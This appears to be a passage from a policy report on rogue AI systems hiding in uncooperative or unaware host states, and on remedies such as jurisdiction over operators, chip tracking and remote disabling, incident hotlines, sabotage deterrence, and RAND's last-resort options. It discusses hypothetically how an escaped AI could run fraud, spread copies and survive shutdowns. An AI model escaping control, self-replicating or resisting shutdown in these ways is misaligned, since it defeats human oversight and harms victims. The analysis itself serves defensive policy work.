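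The same reasoning is much less reassuring about a small rogue AI. If an AI ran a fraud against Americans from one rented server in Barnaul, the local police would receive what looked like another American cybercrime complaint. They might well ignore it, as they seem to ignore most hackers who attack only foreigners. Fear of losing control would affect their decision only if they believed that no human was running the fraud and that the system might turn on Russia. Both would be hard to prove to an unfriendly government.

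China seems less likely to be indifferent. It has specifically described this kind of AI as a risk, and its government closely supervises AI services and the internet. But it might prefer to deal with the AI quietly, keep the weights and tell Washington nothing.

### If the host state knows but cannot act

A government that wants to shut down a rogue AI but lacks the means would gain little from the AI's presence, although a militia or a local official might collect rent. The government would have good reason to fear attacks on its own banks and power stations, and foreign military action on its territory. It would probably accept outside help, which makes this situation easier to resolve than one where a state deliberately protects the AI.

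Countries in this position seldom have much compute. A large cluster needs steady power, cooling, good network links and technicians who can replace failed parts. Someone in a region outside government control might manage this for one server with eight chips, but probably couldn't keep 10,000 chips running there for long.

Stronger states can also lose track of computing on their territory for years. According to bne IntelliNews, Russia freed an estimated 1.5 to 2 gigawatts in Siberia and the Far East by cracking down on illegal cryptocurrency mining. That is more than 100 times the power that 10,000 H100s would need. A large AI cluster would be exposed to the same kind of crackdown because somebody has to supply its electricity, but a single server would barely add to a power bill.

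Legal procedure can also delay a willing and competent government. The Dutch investigation of Zservers took more than a year, even though the police could point to human customers suspected of crimes. A case against a rogue AI may have no such suspect, and the data centre's owner may object to losing equipment. By the time a court decides, copies of the AI may be running in another country.

### If the host state does not know

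A rogue AI would probably be safest where nobody knew about it. The host state would collect some tax and the data centre its rent, and neither would have reason to worry. The AI could go unnoticed because hosting companies often know little about what their customers run, and governments may know little about who owns the chips.

C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, describes the opaque ownership of Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore whose web of owners may have ties to China. It cites press reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion in imports from 2022 to 2025, enough to buy more than 100,000 H100s at $40,000 each. Nobody has linked the company to a rogue AI, but if investigators struggle to establish who owns so many chips, they would have even more trouble learning what a tenant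 is running on a few of them.

Smuggling makes this worse because it leaves a lot of compute with owners who avoid questions for reasons unrelated to rogue AI. A Chinese company with restricted chips has good reason to keep American investigators out, even if it would be alarmed to learn that one of its customers was an AI. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with $3 billion worth of chips moving illegally into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

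A host state's refusal to help starts to matter once someone discovers a rogue AI. Police in Amsterdam would then seize the machines, while police in Barnaul, Russia, might do nothing. Until it is discovered, the AI could hide just as well in a cooperative country. If it relied only on staying unnoticed, it might do best in the United States, which has far more chips than any other country and whose data centres have far more customers.

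Another government would also have to persuade the host that the AI exists. China might suspect that the United States had invented the story to inspect Chinese data centres or find smuggled chips. To convince China, American officials might have to reveal how they traced the AI, and China could use that information to protect its own hackers. American prosecutors face the same difficulty when they ask a foreign government to try a ransomware suspect.

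### People who take AI offshore on purpose

People may also find a refuge for the AI. In *Offshore*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, Nussbaum (2023) argues that companies will move harmful AI to permissive countries just as they move money to tax havens. He imagines a firm that wants to influence an election in a neighbouring country with false stories. A holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from Ireland, rents a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. Each country sees only one part of the business, which may be legal there.

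Nussbaum also compares AI to merchant ships. Many shipowners register their ships in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter rules elsewhere, and the small countries that offer these "flags of convenience" earn good money from them. He argues that if ships can escape regulation despite being large and easy to track, software should escape it even more easily. He expects international cooperation to help, but warns that it may work no better than the fight against money laundering.

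The comparison with ships supports his argument less than he suggests. A ship registered in Panama may never go there, but a data centre has to be in some country, and that country's police can enter it. In his example, all the computing happens in Brazil, so the companies in Bermuda and Guernsey could not keep the servers running if the Brazilian government objected. The people behind the firm also have homes and bank accounts in countries with courts, as HavenCo's customers did.

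Nussbaum is more convincing about the demand. He wrote in 2023 that the most effective systems were large, expensive and owned by firms with a lot to lose. He expected models to become smaller and spread to less careful owners. Open-weight models have since made that prediction partly true, although the best ones still need expensive hardware.

His firm controls its AI, so the AI is not rogue at the start. It could become rogue if the operators gave it money and broad instructions, then abandoned it or lost the ability to stop it. By then it would already have a company, a bank account and a contract with a data centre. In METR's scenario, an AI has to obtain all of these without a legal identity of its own, but a careless or malicious person could supply them in a few days. Investigators could arrest the human operator, but that would not necessarily stop the servers.

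### How strong is the sceptics' case?

The states least willing to help the United States mostly have few chips. China has them, but its government dislikes anything it cannot control. Russia has shown that it will shelter criminals, but it is short of compute and is not building much more. TechCentral.ie reports that only 42 of 128 planned Russian data centre projects are under construction, and that the volume of active construction fell by more than 41% between May 2023 and May 2026. This shortage makes it unlikely that a rogue AI could run on 10,000 H100s in Russia, but it matters much less for a few copies, because even Russia has plenty of servers with eight chips.

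Growth would also attract attention. Every additional fraud produces victims and payments for investigators to follow, and every large purchase of chips involves a seller. An AI might make fewer mistakes than Obrezko or Astamirov did, but copies of the same model may all make the same mistake, and investigators who had recognised it once could look for it everywhere. Some copies could plausibly survive, since police have rarely eliminated a determined criminal network completely, and members of ransomware groups often reappear under new names. But this doesn't show that the copies could keep growing.

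Money limits a rogue AI more than it limits a human fugitive. Yakubets could live in Moscow for years on his savings. An AI running on rented chips must pay about $240,000 a year for each copy of a model like Kimi K2.5, and it can't keep those copies running if its income stops. It could avoid rent by owning the hardware, but someone would have to house and repair it, and export controls make failed chips hard to replace. However, storing a copy of the weights costs almost nothing, and someone could start it again years later, so shutting down every running copy would not guarantee that the AI was gone.

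The sceptics have a stronger case about competition. A rogue AI with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have about 0.06% of the world's AI compute, and the companies and governments trying to stop it could use far more. It would be unlikely to overtake the leading developers unless it used its chips much more efficiently than they do. But it could cause harm without overtaking them. LockBit did its damage with almost 200 affiliates, and a rogue AI could run that many agents on a small fraction of 10,000 chips.

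## What other states could do about an AI hosted in such a state

If investigators traced a rogue AI to a data centre in Siberia and the Russian police ignored them, other governments could still give orders to the companies involved, restrict the supply of chips, negotiate with Moscow or attack the machines. Much would depend on why the host state was not helping. They could inform a government that did not know about the AI and assist one that could not remove it, but they would have to persuade or force a government that was protecting it.

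### Several states can claim authority over one data centre

A data centre is subject to the law of the country it stands in, but other countries may also have a claim. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that international law lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies, so the country where a data centre's operator is headquartered can give the operator orders. The country whose residents use the data centre may also claim authority over their data. And a state may act against conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its territory, which would cover an AI in Siberia that defrauded people in Ohio.

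If a rogue AI rented chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company, the US government could order the company to identify the customer, hand over its records and close the account without help from the Malaysian police. The United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data even when the servers are in another country.

Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their total value, and 56% of the value of projects that reportedly involved AI. The true shares may be quite different, because the researchers used money as a stand-in for computing power and could not identify the operators of projects making up 36% of the value.

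According to Epoch AI's customs figures, 72% of AI compute is in the United States and about 18% is outside both the United States and China. If American companies run 48% of that 18%, the US government can give orders to the operators of roughly 81% of the world's AI compute.

A refuge would be in the remaining fifth, for example in a Siberian data centre with a Russian operator. The American claim to jurisdiction would then rest only on harm to American victims. This may be enough for an indictment, but nobody at the data centre would have to obey an American order.

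A government therefore needs more than a legal claim to have control. According to Richardson and colleagues, control depends on the government's power to enforce its orders, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. For example, a US court could order an American company with a data centre in an unfriendly country to cut off a customer, while the host government ordered it to keep serving that customer. If the company obeyed the court to avoid a fine, the host government could arrest its technicians.

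Chinese data centre operators abroad are concentrated in Africa and South Asia, in countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. If a rogue AI were found in one of their data centres there, China could probably get its account closed faster than the United States could.

These powers are useful only once somebody knows which customer to cut off. Operators could help by keeping better records and checking how customers use their chips.

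### Controlling chips from a distance

Few companies can make the chips that run the best AI models, so governments can control chips more easily than software. Export controls apply in the selling country, so they don't require the host state's cooperation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and governments would use satellites to look for undeclared sites.

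Russia would be very unlikely to admit American inspectors. Satellite images might reveal a data center with 10,000 chips, but they would not reveal one server with eight. Export controls do nothing about chips that are already in the country.

Location verification would show where a chip went after its sale. The chip answers a signal from a server in a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 400 kilometres each way, so the chip cannot be in Russia. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot speed it up. He could have another machine answer instead, unless the chip has a secret key to prove its identity. Hendrycks and colleagues expect several servers to place a chip to within tens to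 hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, could make this compulsory. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, under which the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of the bill becoming law, that exported chips have a mechanism that reveals illegal diversion. This could be a location signal, but the department could also choose periodic inspections at the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that owners could hide chips before a scheduled visit, and argues that inspectors should arrive without warning, as they do at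 nuclear sites.

The bill is not yet law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed and that the text was due within days. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, because Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) listed it in November among three chip bills that Congress might add.

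The chip industry has publicly questioned whether tracking would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

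Tracking would probably help more against smugglers than against a rogue AI. A location signal shows where a chip is but not what it is running, so an AI on legally exported chips in Malaysia would pass every check. The bill covers exported or transferred chips, so it would not affect older chips that stay where they are. If a signal did come from Barnaul, the Americans would still have to ask the Russian police to act on it.

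Remote disabling could solve that problem. In 2025 Foster was planning a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters. He now intends to propose a law in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. If owners had to renew the licence every month, Washington could stop a rogue AI in Russia by refusing to renew the licences for its chips. No other measure short of an attack could switch off a machine in an uncooperative state.

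Such a lock would have weaknesses. Manufacturers could add it to some existing chips by updating their firmware, the basic software that runs the hardware, but a smuggler would have no reason to install the update. A skilled engineer or a capable AI might find a way to remove the lock. Foreign governments would be reluctant to buy chips that the US government could switch off, and might buy Chinese ones instead.

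*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades these and many other tools by technical readiness. The three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. "High" means no technical obstacle remains, and "low" means that nobody has built a working prototype or that important details are still undefined. The table gives some of their grades and adds what each tool would require of the host state.

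| Tool | Readiness | What it needs from the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking shipments through manufacturers and dealers | High | Nothing |
| Inspecting data centres | High | Permission to enter |
| Switching off or limiting chips at the data centre | High | Permission, or a cooperative operator |
| Gathering chips in a few registered data centres | Medium | A law and the will to enforce it |
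| Location tracking built into chips | Low | Nothing |
| Limits on use built into chips | Low | Nothing |
| AI models that run only on particular hardware | Low | Nothing |

Most of the tools that would work without the host's help are not ready. Those that are ready mostly require someone inside the building. The low grade for location tracking may be out of date or too strict, because it dates from 2025 and refers to secure hardware features, while Foster and Nvidia were discussing a simpler signal that a chip would send when it comes online.

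### No hotline for an AI incident

Diplomacy should work best with a host state that does not know about the AI or cannot remove it. But Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* argues that governments have no channel for a quick joint response to AI incidents.

Its example is Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In December 2025 Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, including children. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain opened an investigation and French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network linked to it. xAI then blocked the images only in places where they were illegal. The closest thing to a shared channel is the Budapest Convention's network of police contacts, who are on call day and night, but it covers only cybercrime and only the convention's members, which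 do not include Russia or China.

The Grok case is imperfect evidence for the value of a hotline. Governments found out about the images within days and knew which company was responsible, but they lacked power over it because it was in another country. A rogue AI could present the opposite problem, because Chinese officials could easily shut down a server in Shenzhen but might not know what it was running until somebody told them.

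Just Security proposes that national AI safety institutes, including China's, exchange data within 24 to 48 hours on any incident that crosses borders. Pairs of governments would also sign notification agreements, similar to nuclear hotlines, that could start working within months. Each government would promise at least a minimum response that its existing laws allow. Russia is not among the countries named for the first group, but it could still sign a notification agreement with the United States.

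A warning is useful only if the other government believes it and decides to act. The expert channel the United States and Russia opened in 2021 took months to produce arrests and collapsed within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine. A rogue AI could copy itself to other countries in far less time, so governments would need a working channel before the incident, preferably one they had agreed to keep open during unrelated crises.

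On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight of AI, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Russia and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could include the two governments that matter most here. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. A government that wanted to keep a rogue AI for itself could sign the compact without disclosing that it had the AI.

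### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to use or threaten force if a rival's AI project becomes dangerous enough. They reason that a state that loses control of a powerful AI endangers every other state, because the AI could spread or attack across borders. If the state keeps control, it may use the AI to dominate its rivals. Either way, the rivals have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds.

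Other states could probably attack or sabotage a large data centre, because such sites are hard to protect. No current defence can stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground, and building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual. Hackers and disloyal employees could still damage an underground site. A government that understands this should hesitate to begin a reckless project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

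The plan sets out a series of increasingly serious actions. A state would start by spying on the project, then sabotage it secretly, for example by making its chips fail more often. It could go on to open cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and then to physical attacks, though according to the plan these would probably be unnecessary. The last step is wider hostilities. Stuxnet, a computer program aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, is a precedent for secret sabotage.

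The plan is mainly about large projects that governments run or approve, but its first step also applies to a host state that knowingly shelters a rogue AI. Other states would also be in danger but would get none of the benefit. The threat of sabotage could also make milder measures more effective, because a government might accept inspections to avoid an attack.

Deterrence works less well against a small rogue AI. A government cannot comply with a threat if it does not know about the server hosting the AI or is too weak to remove the AI. The AI might lose little from an attack if it had copies elsewhere. Bombing a data centre in Russia or China would risk war with a nuclear power, a far greater danger than an AI committing fraud from a few servers. The threat could also give a government that had just discovered a rogue AI a reason to hide the discovery.

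### Deciding whom to blame

A government also needs to know who is behind an attack before it retaliates. RAND, an American research organisation, explored this problem in four exercises that began in spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). The 50 participants, including current and former officials, played the president's senior security advisers. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

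The participants considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible for the attack, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly prepare for war with China while asking for its close cooperation, so participants in every exercise wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any crisis.

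They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. According to Smith and colleagues, many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as the scenario assumed.

The exercises show how American officials might reason, not how a rogue AI would behave. They also made attribution easier than it might be in practice, because the organisers told the participants that AI agents were responsible. An attack from servers in Russia would be especially hard to attribute. The Russian security services have used criminal hackers before, so Washington would suspect them and would find it hard to tell whether a Russian denial was honest.

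### RAND's assessment of the last resorts

Another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), considers an AI that is spreading around the world and threatens a catastrophe. It examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly, alone and on a global scale.

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would create an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a field strong enough to do this over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. By that estimate, covering Russia's 17 million square kilometres would take about 170.

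Even this might not destroy the right machines, because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength. The pulse could instead wreck the power grid, which people would need in order to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable at all.

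Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard. The United States could try to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that tell other networks where to send data, but it would need control of nearly all these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad. It could also try to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. This would be easier to arrange because nine of the 12 organisations that run the root servers are American. But other servers keep copies of the information, and most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and do without names.

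Governments could also disconnect the undersea cables and exchange points (buildings where networks connect) that carry most internet traffic. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of cables would disrupt most of it. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still carry some. A shutdown would make it harder for the AI's copies to spread or coordinate but would not delete them. It would also interrupt banking, emergency services and the search for the AI.

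The third response would be to use other AI tools against the rogue AI. Some would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible to use up the processing power it needs. Others would search for it and delete it. Neither kind would need the host state's permission, but Russia or China would probably regard either as a cyberattack. Such tools are still speculative, and Vermeer warns that they could also get out of control.

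He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on preventing such an AI from spreading and on planning together before a crisis. His study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Those would suit an AI in one known place much better, but foreign governments would need either the host state's consent or sabotage to carry them out.

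### Copies survive shutdowns, but still need chips

A raid, a power cut or a missile can stop an AI in one place, but not its copies elsewhere. Vox notes that systems such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres.

The chance of shutting down every copy of an AI falls quickly as the number of copies grows. Suppose an AI has copies at ten sites, and the authorities have a 90% chance of shutting down each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of shutting down all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If one of the sites is in an uncooperative state where the chance is only 10%, the chance of shutting down all ten falls to about 4%.

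Real outcomes would not be independent, because investigators who found one copy might discover payments or software that led them to the others. That would improve their chances, but they might still miss copies of the weights in storage. Barnett and colleagues warn that preventing the use of powerful weights becomes very difficult once they reach the public or malicious people. A model that ran only on particular hardware would be much harder to revive, but Barnett and colleagues rate this kind of restriction among the least ready tools.

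Stored weights can't run without chips, so controls on chips remain useful after the weights have spread. Suppose a rogue AI has 100 servers and loses 10% of them to shutdowns each month. If it can replace only half of those losses, it will have about 50 servers after 14 months. If it can add 15% a month while still losing 10%, it will have about 200.

Export controls make each shutdown more damaging in Russia because replacement chips are scarce there. They help much less in Malaysia or the United States, where an AI with enough money could rent another server. However, the authorities in those countries are more likely to keep shutting it down. China is a harder case because it has far more chips than Russia and makes some of its own. An AI that lost a server there could rent another from a Chinese company using Chinese chips, and only the Chinese government could stop it.
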